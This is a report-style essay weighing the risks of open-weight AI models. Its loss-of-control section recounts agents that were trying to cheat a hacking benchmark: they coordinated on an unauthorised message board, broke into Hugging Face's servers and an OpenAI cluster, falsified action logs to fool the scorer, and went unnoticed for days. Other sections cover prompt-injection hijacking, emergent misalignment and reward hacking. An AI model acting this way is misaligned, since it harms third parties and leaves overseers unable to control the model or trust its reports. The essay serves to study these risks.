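### Should expert-level models ever be open?

One possible rule is that developers should never publish the weights of a model with expert-level skill in virology, because a pandemic could kill millions and a developer who underestimates a model cannot recall the weights after publishing them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that there may be many malicious but otherwise average people who would kill millions if they had an easy way to do it. His company sells closed models, so it would benefit from limits on open ones.

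The opposing view is that practical barriers keep the added risk small. Guerra calls getting information from a model "one small step" on a long path, and Olvera points out that the developers of biological weapons have usually been teams with years of experience and institutional support. If attackers fail mainly because they lack skill and materials, a model that explains the theory better adds little risk.

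Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people rely too much on this reassurance. They and their colleagues at SecureBio have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, and they say the simplest route to biological harm needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the participants without AI taught themselves to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult, but only about one in 17 of all participants completed the core tasks.

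The two sides may also disagree about what to do even if they agree that the added probability is small. If a release raises the yearly probability of an attack that kills a million people by 1 in 100,000, it causes 10 expected additional deaths a year, which the benefits of medical research with the model might easily outweigh. If it raises the probability by 1 in 1,000, it causes 1,000 expected additional deaths a year. Researchers cannot distinguish between these two probabilities with a trial of 153 people.

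Restrictions also hinder honest scientists. The blog post *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes how a biology researcher asked several models about a method for preparing patients' samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The open-weight models answered, and the expert who graded the reports rated two of them better than the older Claude Opus 5. The test used one question and one grader, but it shows why some biologists want models that no provider can restrict. Guerra prefers managed access, in which only verified researchers can use the most powerful tools. That is possible with a hosted model but not with one that anyone can download.

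A ban on expert-level models would also need a definition of "expert", and one based on written tests would set the threshold too low to prevent much. On external tests, OpenAI's altered version of gpt-oss-120b scored about the same as o3, which had already outperformed most virologists in written testing. OpenAI kept the altered version private, but the original weights are public, so a well-funded expert team could try to make a similar one. A rule adopted now could reduce the risk only from models well beyond this level, such as one that helps beginners succeed in a laboratory or helps trained biologists do something they could not do before.

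## Malfunctions: unreliable behaviour and inherited flaws

A model can also cause unintended harm by getting something wrong. It makes the same mistakes whether or not its developer publishes the weights, but publication affects who can find and fix those mistakes and how many faulty copies stay in use.

### Invented facts, faulty code and bias

Lawyers have filed briefs citing court cases that an AI system made up, and a chatbot has told a customer about a nonexistent discount for bereaved passengers. Specialists call such inventions hallucinations. Bengio and colleagues also list arithmetic errors, outdated information and code with security flaws. They report that many kinds of failure became less common during 2025, but that no combination of methods made models reliable enough for critical work. In one study they cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions,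 though the figure would vary with the questions and models. Leading models can already pass medical exams, so exam results are a poor measure of how safe their advice is.

Coding errors are easier to measure because a computer can check the result. In July 2026, CAISI had models rewrite existing programs in another programming language and ran hidden tests on the new versions. The open-weight GLM-5.2 passed 42% of the tests, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5 and 80% for Claude Mythos Preview. On SWE-bench Verified, an older, public set of coding problems, the same three models scored 75%, 81% and 90%. A company that chose GLM-5.2 for its public scores might therefore get much buggier code than it expected. The difference in test results comes from how good the models are, so publishing GPT-5.5's weights would not make its code worse.

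Bias is an error that consistently favours or harms one group or point of view. Some researchers have found that chatbots are more likely to do harmful things in languages that are rare in their training data, so a Swahili speaker may get a less safe product than an English speaker using the same model. Bias can also be political. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that in one of CAISI's datasets, DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. CAISI tested the downloaded weights rather than DeepSeek's online service, so the slant is probably in the weights, and anyone who builds on the model starts with it.

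### Why agents leave less time to step in

If a chatbot drafts an email to the wrong person, the user can notice before sending it, but an agent may write and send it in the same second. Bengio and colleagues mention an agent that exposed a user's private picture by passing it to another company's tool before the user could object.

Unreliable behaviour can do more harm when several agents work together. One agent might divide a review of scientific papers among five others, and a mistake by any of them could spread into the rest of the work before a person reads it. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence so far of such failures in real use.

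An employer can require a person to approve every action an AI agent takes, but an agent that takes 200 actions in ten minutes leaves that person three seconds for each. Few people would check properly at that speed, and people tend to trust a system that has usually been right. Limiting what the agent is allowed to do is more practical. Whoever runs the agent can set these limits, whether the model is open-weight or closed.

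### One flaw and its descendants

Suppose a developer publishes a model that fills gaps in tables with plausible numbers instead of leaving them blank. A small company fine-tunes the model to read Portuguese insurance documents and publishes its variant. A software firm uses the variant to build a claims-processing product, and 50 insurers install it. Eight months later, an accountant at one of them notices that the product has been inventing repair costs.

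The original developer retrains the model and publishes a corrected version within a week, but the correction doesn't reach the insurers automatically. The small company fine-tuned the old weights, so it has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new ones and test the result. The software firm then has to replace the variant in its product, and each insurer has to install the update. If 70% of the companies at each of these three stages act, about 34% of affected users get the correction (0.7³). At 90%, about 27% are still left with the flaw. If the small company has closed, nobody further down the chain gets the correction unless someone else redoes its work.

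Tse and colleagues warn that biases, weaknesses to attack and an ability to game monitoring can spread from a few popular base models to the models built on them. Fine-tuning may hide a flaw or happen to remove it, so testing the base model is not enough to tell whether a particular variant has it. Some users will not know which base model their product contains. Researchers have methods for tracing which models a model was built from, but Bengio and colleagues say thoroughly mapping the open-weight models in use would take large projects.

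If the insurers' product had sent its requests to a hosted model, the provider could have replaced the model overnight and corrected all 50 at once. But a provider can also make a product worse for everyone. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later, and described its mistakes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT's users could not decline the update. Someone running an open-weight model could have kept the old version, but anyone who had installed the bad one would have had to notice the problem and switch back.

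Providers of hosted models often let business customers stay on a dated version for a while, which gives them time to test its successor, but the provider decides when to retire the old one.

### Harmless training that weakens refusals

An attacker can fine-tune a model to stop it refusing harmful requests, but a company can do this by accident. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and helpful answers. The model then complied with about 16% of harmful test requests, up from under 1%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's API, also became less safe.

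A likely reason is that fine-tuning changes the same weights that make the model refuse. If the new examples contain thousands of helpful answers and no refusals, the model moves towards answering everything. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) confirmed the problem in the same Llama model. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples that the researchers had selected for their effect, many of them lists or mathematics problems, the model answered more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with fewer than 20% when the examples were chosen at random.

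Both results come from a small 2023 model, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models behave. Tse and colleagues still listed the problem among the accident risks of open-weight models in 2026. A provider that offers fine-tuning can test the customer's version afterwards and keep applying its own filters. A shop that fine-tunes a downloaded model to answer questions about deliveries has only the safeguards it adds itself, and it may not think to test how the model responds to dangerous requests, such as questions about explosives.

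Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to the same questions.

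The researchers also trained the model on the same flawed code in examples where the user asked for it for a computer security class. That version did not become harmful in general, so the flaws in the code were not enough to cause the change. It seems to matter that the assistant was deceiving someone. Open-weight models showed the effect too, though often more weakly. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues later produced it with bad medical advice and risky financial advice, even in a model with half a billion weights.

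These training sets consisted entirely of bad examples. A few mistakes in a company's data pose less risk, but training a model on thousands of careless answers could make it worse in ways the company's own tests do not cover. The effect occurred in GPT-4o, so keeping the weights private does not prevent it, though OpenAI can still withdraw a customer's harmful version.

### Hijacked agents and the tests of DeepSeek

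Hidden instructions in an email can hijack an agent, for example by making it forward its user's passwords. The attacker's part is malicious use, but the agent has also malfunctioned because it did something its user never asked for.

In September 2025, CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on leading American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and gave away login details. In one of the attacks, according to Ticong, the older R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. By then, downloads of DeepSeek's models had increased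 by nearly 1,000% since January, so there were many copies that DeepSeek could not repair.

CAISI has a stake in the comparison because part of its job is to advance American leadership in AI. It is part of the US Department of Commerce and was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate advanced Chinese models. In the announcement of the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

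The numbers may still be right, and CAISI has published results that favour a Chinese developer, such as GLM-5.2's resistance to publicly known hijacking attacks. But the DeepSeek tests compare Chinese models with American ones, and one of the four American models was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, so they are not a comparison of open-weight models with closed ones. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI left the closed models' hosted safeguards on. Customers use the models that way, but it makes it harder to tell how robust the weights themselves are.

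*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 open-weight and closed models. An attack usually succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and showed no sign of it in its final answer. In one scenario, the agent had to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary of urgent messages, which would still look normal to the user.

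Attacks succeeded against every model at least some of the time, from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed Google model. DeepSeek's open-weight model was among the 13 tested, so it did no worse than Google's. Gemini had its step-by-step reasoning on, while the organisers had switched it off for most of the others, and some models may have faced better attackers. Even so, the result suggests that open-weight models are not always the easiest to hijack.

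A low success rate gives only limited protection, because an attacker can send many emails. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. At 8.5%, about 11 attempts would give the same chance. Real attackers would probably succeed less often, since the contestants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger.

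Some open-weight models also appeared less robust. The organisers found 95 successful attacks on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen that did not work on any closed model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks developed against more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. An attack that succeeds against a robust model may therefore work on many others.

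### Do more inspectors find more flaws?

Supporters of open release argue that a model has fewer hidden faults if anyone can examine it. Tse and colleagues add that outsiders can look for biases and bugs, and check a developer's claims about a model.

The hijacking competition shows that outsiders can find many weaknesses without the weights, because most successful attacks required only sending text to a model and seeing what it did. The organisers offered $40,000 in prizes and have since repeated the competition several times. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a larger contest that Reflection is sponsoring with other developers and in which it has entered its own model, Beam. A closed developer can get much of the benefit of outside inspection by taking part in such contests.

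Open weights matter more after someone finds a flaw. The organisers shared attacks on closed models with the companies concerned and with the British and American government institutes. But they published the 95 attacks on Qwen, so anyone could use them to train a safer version or to attack an agent built on the old one.

Outsiders have sometimes fixed flaws in open-weight models themselves. In 2024, the founders of Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, compared several published implementations of Google's Gemma and found eight bugs, including small rounding errors that made fine-tuning less accurate. Developers then corrected the software that many people use to run Gemma. The bugs were in the code around the weights, and a closed provider's customers cannot inspect the equivalent code. Huawei and Zhejiang University went further and changed a model's behaviour by producing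 DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1. Ticong reports that, by Huawei's own assessment, it blocks nearly all common threats. People who keep using the original R1 do not get this protection.

A few successful repairs cannot show how many flaws nobody noticed. A better test would compare how long similar flaws persist in open-weight and closed models, and count the faulty copies still in use after the developer publishes a correction. Nobody appears to have run such a test yet.

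## Malfunctions: loss of control

Loss of control is a hypothetical malfunction that, unlike most, people could not end by noticing the fault and switching the system off. Bengio and colleagues define it as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control either extremely costly or impossible to regain. Some experts think it could end in human extinction. Others find that implausible, because they expect that AI systems will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

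### Three conditions

Loss of control requires a system with abilities that could undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a setting that gives it the opportunity.

The abilities that could let an AI system escape human control include carrying out long plans, deceiving and persuading people, recognising tests, getting around monitoring and copying itself. Experts disagree about which combination would be enough, but a system would probably have to use several together over a long period.

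Training can accidentally produce a tendency to escape control. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, human feedback made a model better at convincing people that its answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the coin's old location. A person could also tell a system to escape control, out of malice or a belief that people should have less control over AI.

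The risk from loss of control grows with the importance of the systems an agent can reach and the permissions it has there. A chatbot that only answers customers' questions can do little damage, but an agent with administrator rights on a cloud platform can create new computing resources for itself.

These conditions apply only to active loss of control. In the passive form, people hand over control themselves, so the system doesn't need to be able to deceive them or escape. Publishing weights would affect the passive form mainly by making AI cheaper and more widely used.

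In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities but were not capable enough to cause loss of control. Agents failed at long tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. Models that misbehaved in experiments usually failed in basic ways or got caught. This judgement was based on evidence from before December 2025, and events in July 2026 tested it.

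### The attack on Hugging Face

That month, OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of several models, including an unreleased research model trained to be persistent. Each agent had a task from ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems in which the agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, and had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do at their best. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some of the tasks were impossible.

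Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one of them set up a message board without permission, and others soon found it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. The three investigators also found that the agents divided up the work, and that some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Two of the investigators work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

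The agents had already found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flags, and they hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. About 700 agents joined the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours beforehand. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. The attack could not have improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag.

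In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another posted "GO" on the board. A few agents refused to take part. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had falsified some of the record of their actions. Where the researchers saw reasoning about the falsification, it was always about fooling the scorer rather than people.

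On 12 July many of the agents' runs ended at once, for reasons investigators could not establish. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access the next day. OpenAI still did not know its models were responsible, and agents went on to gain full administrator access to one of its own research clusters. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the activity. They began stopping the tests, and on 20 July they connected the activity to the attack on Hugging Face. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all known work involving that model family and locked away the weights, though it found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

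OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, a team there had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff investigating another alert advised that there was no need to stop the test.

Wijk and colleagues' account is the most independent one available, but it has limits. They spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the transcripts. OpenAI defined the scope of their work and could redact their report, though they say the report notes any redaction that was important to their conclusions.

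### Why it was not loss of control as defined

The attack began on 8 July and harmed another company. Nobody had ordered it, and OpenAI took 11 days to notice it. But OpenAI could regain control by shutting down its own computers and rebuilding the cluster, which was expensive but far from the extreme cost in Bengio and colleagues' definition. *AI会否失控毁灭人类？*, an article in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, similarly distinguishes a single break-in from a system that can hold resources for a long time and stop people from intervening.

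Part of the disagreement is about words, because some people use the term "loss of control" more broadly than others. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines it as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. By that definition, OpenAI arguably lost control for almost two weeks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says that "significant loss of control events" are already happening, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*.

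The February judgement's claim that agents could not adapt to unexpected obstacles is out of date, at least for this model. The agents found previously unknown flaws in other companies' software, and the message board let new agents continue the work of those whose runs had ended. The judgement's claim that people usually catch misbehaviour also looks weaker, since Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did.

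No known case contradicts the conclusion that AI systems could not yet escape control for good. But the July incident does not show how hard it would be to stop a system that resisted, because the agents were trying to pass a test and had little reason to fight a shutdown. Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation who was speaking for himself, argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. In his view, the main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely. These are differences in tendency rather than ability. He thinks a group of AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances,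 so their findings cannot settle whether he is right.

Later reports suggest that such tendencies need watching. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* repeats an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that some unreleased models show signs of concealing their reasoning. If that is true, developers will find it harder to detect similar incidents by reading what their models write.

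### Shutting down and monitoring private copies

OpenAI ended the incident by stopping every run and blocking access to the weights, which it could do only because nobody else had them. Finding the last version still took another six days. If 300 organisations were running an open-weight model with the same fault and 95% of them stopped within a day of a warning, 15 would still be running it.

It might still be possible to contain the fault. A file on a disk does nothing until someone runs it, and each of the 15 organisations could switch off its own agents. The number of copies matters most if many operators ignore the warning, or if an agent can move to computers whose owners do not know it is there.

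Private operators also don't have to monitor their agents. OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. If an unprotected agent did so in 1 of 50 runs, for example, 10,000 runs would lead to about 200 attacks, compared with at most 2 with these protections. OpenAI also says that its monitoring of the models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI was assessing its own products and by then knew what to look for.

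Someone who downloads a model gets none of these protections unless they build them themselves. OpenAI had not applied them to the July tests either. Keeping the weights private let OpenAI monitor and stop the agents, but did not ensure that it would do so in time. A careful hospital using an open-weight model might monitor its agents more closely than a closed developer monitors some of its experiments.

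### Altered models

Some agents refused to join the attack, which suggests training had given them some restraint. Anyone with the weights can weaken such restraint by fine-tuning, as in the tests of refusals, and may do so unintentionally. OpenAI trained its research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. During one of the training runs that contributed to it, the model became more likely to look for hidden files and probe the limits of its tools. OpenAI thinks training rewarded this behaviour and may have made the later attack more likely.

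A small software firm could make the same mistake with an open-weight model. Suppose it wants an agent that keeps working on difficult bugs, and rewards the agent whenever a program passes its tests. The agent may learn to tamper with the tests. OpenAI did not catch the problem before July despite having far more staff and computing power, so the firm would probably miss it too.

Some people might remove the restraint deliberately. Bengio and colleagues mention that users who become attached to AI systems may want to free them from restrictions for ethical reasons. They would need the provider's help or a way around its controls to do this with a closed model, but they could train and run their own version of an open-weight model. Nobody knows how many people would want to do this, or whether they could direct a future system to undermine human control.

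### Self-replication and models that anyone can download

To survive a shutdown, an AI agent would need a copy of a model running somewhere else. It would have to get money or access to computers, obtain the model's weights, install them and keep the copy running. If the weights are public, it can download them instead of having to steal them.

Published tests from 2024 and 2025 gave mixed results. In one laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues cite, a model copied code and weights to new servers when given the opportunity. The researchers had told the model that the weights were its own, and it did not have to steal them from a protected system or pay for the servers. In 2025, AISI tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o on tasks relevant to self-replication. Both did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power, but their results on other tasks varied more. Bengio and colleagues concluded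 that models could not reliably complete key steps, such as passing cloud companies' identity checks.

These results probably understate what the best models can do now, because the July agents gained administrator access to computers at two companies. But the July attack did not test self-replication, and breaking into a computer is different from keeping a large model running on it unnoticed.

Suppose an agent has to complete four independent steps, one of which is obtaining model weights, and has a 50% chance at each. Its chance of completing all four is about 6% (0.5⁴). If it can download the weights instead of stealing them, only three uncertain steps remain and the chance doubles to 12.5%. If another of the steps is finding enough hardware, and the agent has only a 1% chance of doing so, public weights raise its overall chance from about 0.1% to 0.25%, which is still small. Public weights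 therefore add more to the chance of success as the other steps become easier. The hardware step has already become easier for some strong models, since GLM-5.3 fits in far less memory than Kimi K3.

A closed model's agent that downloaded an open-weight model would not be copying itself, however. The downloaded model would usually be less capable and might not share the agent's goal, so the agent would have to give it that goal through instructions or fine-tuning. The July incident suggests that instructions might sometimes be enough to make the downloaded model help. Agents built on two different OpenAI models used the same message board, and OpenAI says the attack happened partly because agents adopted goals from one another.

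### The evidence from 2026

None of the 2026 incidents described here began with an open-weight model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic has also reported agents escaping from test environments to cheat on tasks. METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Keeping weights private has not been enough to prevent such behaviour.

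This record does not show that open-weight models are safer. The large closed developers have had the most capable models, run enormous numbers of tests and sometimes let outsiders investigate. Someone whose private agent breaks out of a test environment may never notice, and may have good reason not to report it. OpenAI expects open-source models to reach comparable abilities soon. Epoch AI estimated in October that they were six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. If that gap holds, they would reach the July level in early 2027.

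Tse and colleagues point out that open weights also help researchers work on alignment. Wijk and colleagues did not have this advantage in the July investigation. They could not run the model that was mainly responsible, and OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. If the model had been open-weight, other laboratories could have repeated the test and examined the model's internals to find the causes of its behaviour, but they could also have made it more dangerous. Findings from weaker open-weight models also may not apply to the best closed ones.

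### Concordia AI and Z.ai's exclusion

Tse and colleagues left loss of control and systemic risks out of their November 2026 framework because they found "no substantial evidence" that open release made either worse. Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, publishes open-weight models and so has an interest in that conclusion.

The claim is defensible as a description of the evidence, because no documented incident shows an open-weight model escaping control, let alone an escape that a closed provider would have stopped. But the same framework adopts limits on unacceptable loss-of-control outcomes from an earlier one that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Lab. Tse and colleagues discuss loss of monitoring, removable safeguards and irreversible release as causes of malicious use and accidents. Each could also make it harder to stop an agent that nobody had told to attack.

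The lack of incidents is more reassuring if an incident would probably have come to light. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that open release makes loss of control more likely and that, if it does, there was an 80% chance of seeing clear evidence by now. Finding none should lower the 50% estimate to about 17% (0.5 × 0.2 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5)). If the chance of seeing clear evidence was only 10%, the estimate should fall only to about 47%.

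The second case is closer to the situation in late 2026. Open-weight models have only recently approached the abilities of the July agents, and outsiders cannot see most private copies running. Leaving loss of control out of a framework for open-weight models therefore relies too much on the lack of evidence. The argument for leaving it out would be stronger if researchers gave open-weight agents the July tasks in a secure environment, with and without safeguards, and found that the agents stopped when they could not solve the tasks.

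## Systemic risks: concentration, dependence, jobs and autonomy

Systemic risks can arise even when nobody misuses a model and the model works as intended. Suppose a nurse who spent four years caring for her father applies to all 30 hospitals in her region. If people read the applications, about one hospital in ten would overlook the gap in her career, so she could expect about three interviews. But all 30 hospitals use the same AI model to rank applicants, and it ranks people with long career gaps low, as each hospital instructed. She gets no interviews because every hospital screens applicants the same way, though none meant to shut her out of her profession.

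Publishing a model's weights can affect systemic harms by changing who controls the models people depend on, and by making AI cheaper and so more widely used. Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release worsens systemic risks, but they count weaker market concentration and a narrower digital divide among its benefits. Anyone who credits open release with these benefits to society also has to consider whether it harms society.

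### Competition among applications

Some companies develop AI models, and others sell products built on them, such as a program that drafts contracts. Open weights make it easier to enter the product market, because a small firm can skip pre-training and choose among competing hosts.

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) measured this competition using data from May to September 2025 from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from applications to models run by many companies. Sixteen hosts offered DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold access to GPT-5. Five providers offered Claude Sonnet 4, another closed model, but all charged the same price. Weighted by use, open models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens and closed models $1.86.

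These low prices attracted few customers. Open models handled about 20% of the tokens and earned 4% of the revenue, although they scored about 90% as high as closed models on a test of graduate-level science questions. They got 63% to 88% less use than closed models with similar prices and test scores. Nagle and Yue suggest that the cost of switching, trust in familiar brands and wariness of foreign models might explain this, but their data cannot show which of these reasons matter.

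They estimate that customers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching. They took each closed model that had a cheaper open competitor with a higher test score, and assumed all its use moved to that competitor. That would have cut spending on OpenRouter by about 71%, a percentage they then applied to a total market of $35.1 billion. MIT Sloan quotes Nagle as saying that most organisations "don't need to be paying six times as much" for a small improvement.

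The estimate is shaky because OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the market and its users are unusually willing to try different models. It also relies on higher test scores indicating better products, which is doubtful if some open-weight developers train on public test questions. Nagle and Yue estimated that open models had actually saved much less, between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year.

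Open models have probably gained customers since then. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, a post on an investor's blog, puts their share of OpenRouter's tokens at 69.1% in a later snapshot. Their share of revenue must be much smaller, because at the average prices of summer 2025, 69.1% of tokens would bring in only about 22% of revenue. *State of AI* (2026), which analyses 100 trillion tokens from the same service, similarly describes closed models as handling high-value tasks and open models as handling cheaper, high-volume ones.

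### Competition among developers

The effect on competition among developers is less certain. A company with many customers can spread the cost of pre-training over more of them than a newcomer can. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimates that three providers account for about 88% of US businesses' use of language models through APIs. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) cites this estimate to argue for open weights. Its author works for the developer Reflection, which signed the July 2026 letter against prohibiting them.

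Published weights could weaken the leaders' position. A new developer can study a rival's model, start from its weights, and win attention by publishing its own. But a developer earns little from each copy of a model that anyone may host. Suppose a start-up spends $200 million on a model and needs to charge $2 per million tokens to recover it. If a large company then publishes an equally good model, and hosts sell it for $0.25, the start-up may never be able to pay for its next one. The large company can afford this because it makes its money from advertising or renting out computers. In that case, open release would lower prices this year but leave customers fewer developers to choose from later. Nobody has shown which effect is larger.

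Download records can at least show whether open-weight models come from many developers or few. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyses 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. One of its measures of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of each supplier's market share. The index is 1 for a monopoly and 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 for four suppliers with 25% each. If one of the four has 70% and the others have 10% each, it is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52.

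Concentration fell for several years and then began to rise. Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together supplied 40% to 60% of downloads. Their share collapsed after the release of Stable Diffusion, when thousands of individuals and online groups began publishing their own variants. In 2025 concentration rose again, as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models together accounted for 14% of recent downloads.

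The rise has continued among language models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models. Qwen models had 153.6 million downloads in February 2026, more than twice the combined total for eight other leading developers. Downloads are a rough guide to use, because automated software fetches some small models repeatedly, while a company that serves a million customers from its own copy may count only once.

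The leading supplier of open models has also changed quickly, from Mistral, a French company, at the end of 2023 to Meta and then Alibaba. Meta's Llama models were the base for 44% of new variants in August 2024 and 11% in February 2026. This suggests that users of open models can leave a leading supplier without much trouble, and that they tend to gather around the next one.

### Ten products on one model

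Suppose ten pharmacies in a town each use an AI product to check whether patients' medicines are safe to take together. On the day the health service introduces a new prescription form, each product has a 5% chance of failing, and a pharmacy whose product fails must close. Suppose also that all products built on the same model fail together. The table compares products built on independent models with products that share one.

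| Models behind the ten products | Expected failures | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent models | 0.5 | 40% | About 1 in 10 trillion |
| Two models, five products each | 0.5 | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| One shared model | 0.5 | 5% | 5% |

The expected number of failures is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 whether the ten products share a model or use independent ones. But the chance that all ten fail together is 5% with a shared model, compared with 0.05¹⁰ with independent models.

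Sharing a model makes failures rarer but much worse. If one pharmacy closes, its patients can go to another, but if all ten close, they may go without their medicine. Adding one more model would make a total failure 20 times less likely if the models failed independently. Real models are not fully independent, because developers use similar data and methods, and two products may contain variants of the same base model without their makers knowing. The chance that all ten fail is therefore probably well above the figure for independent models.

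### Withdrawn models and shared flaws

Open weights protect products built on an AI model from problems with its provider. A company that hosts a closed model might go bankrupt, suffer an outage or retire the model, and every product that depends on its servers would stop working. If the weights are public, the makers of those products can move to another host or run the model themselves for as long as they like.

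They get no such protection if the problem is in the weights, because every host runs the same ones. The World Economic Forum article warns against relying on a few closed providers and gives two examples of how one weakness can spread, the US corn blight of 1970 and the worldwide computer outage of 2024. In the outage, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers at once, and a bad update to a hosted model could cause similarly widespread failures. The blight is closer to a flaw in an open-weight model. The fungus spread because most of the corn plants shared a genetic weakness, and owning their crops did not protect farmers from it.

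Open release can lead many developers to build on one base model. According to Lambert and Brand, Qwen models were the base for 69% of new variants of the main open language models in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. Tse and colleagues warn that flaws in a few popular base models could cause failures in many products at once. But Qwen is a family of models, with 66 in the Qwen3 series alone, and a flaw in one may be absent from another. Many variants also have very few users.

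Many users also depend on the same few groups to repackage models. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups, which mostly convert models into formats that run on ordinary computers, accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. A conversion mistake by one of them could affect models from several developers.

A closed market with three main providers also has few independent models, so it is unclear whether open release makes joint failures more likely overall. Open release probably makes failures caused by a provider less likely and failures caused by a widely copied flaw harder to end. Measuring the net effect would require knowing which model each hospital, bank or pharmacy uses, and most do not publish this.

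### National dependence

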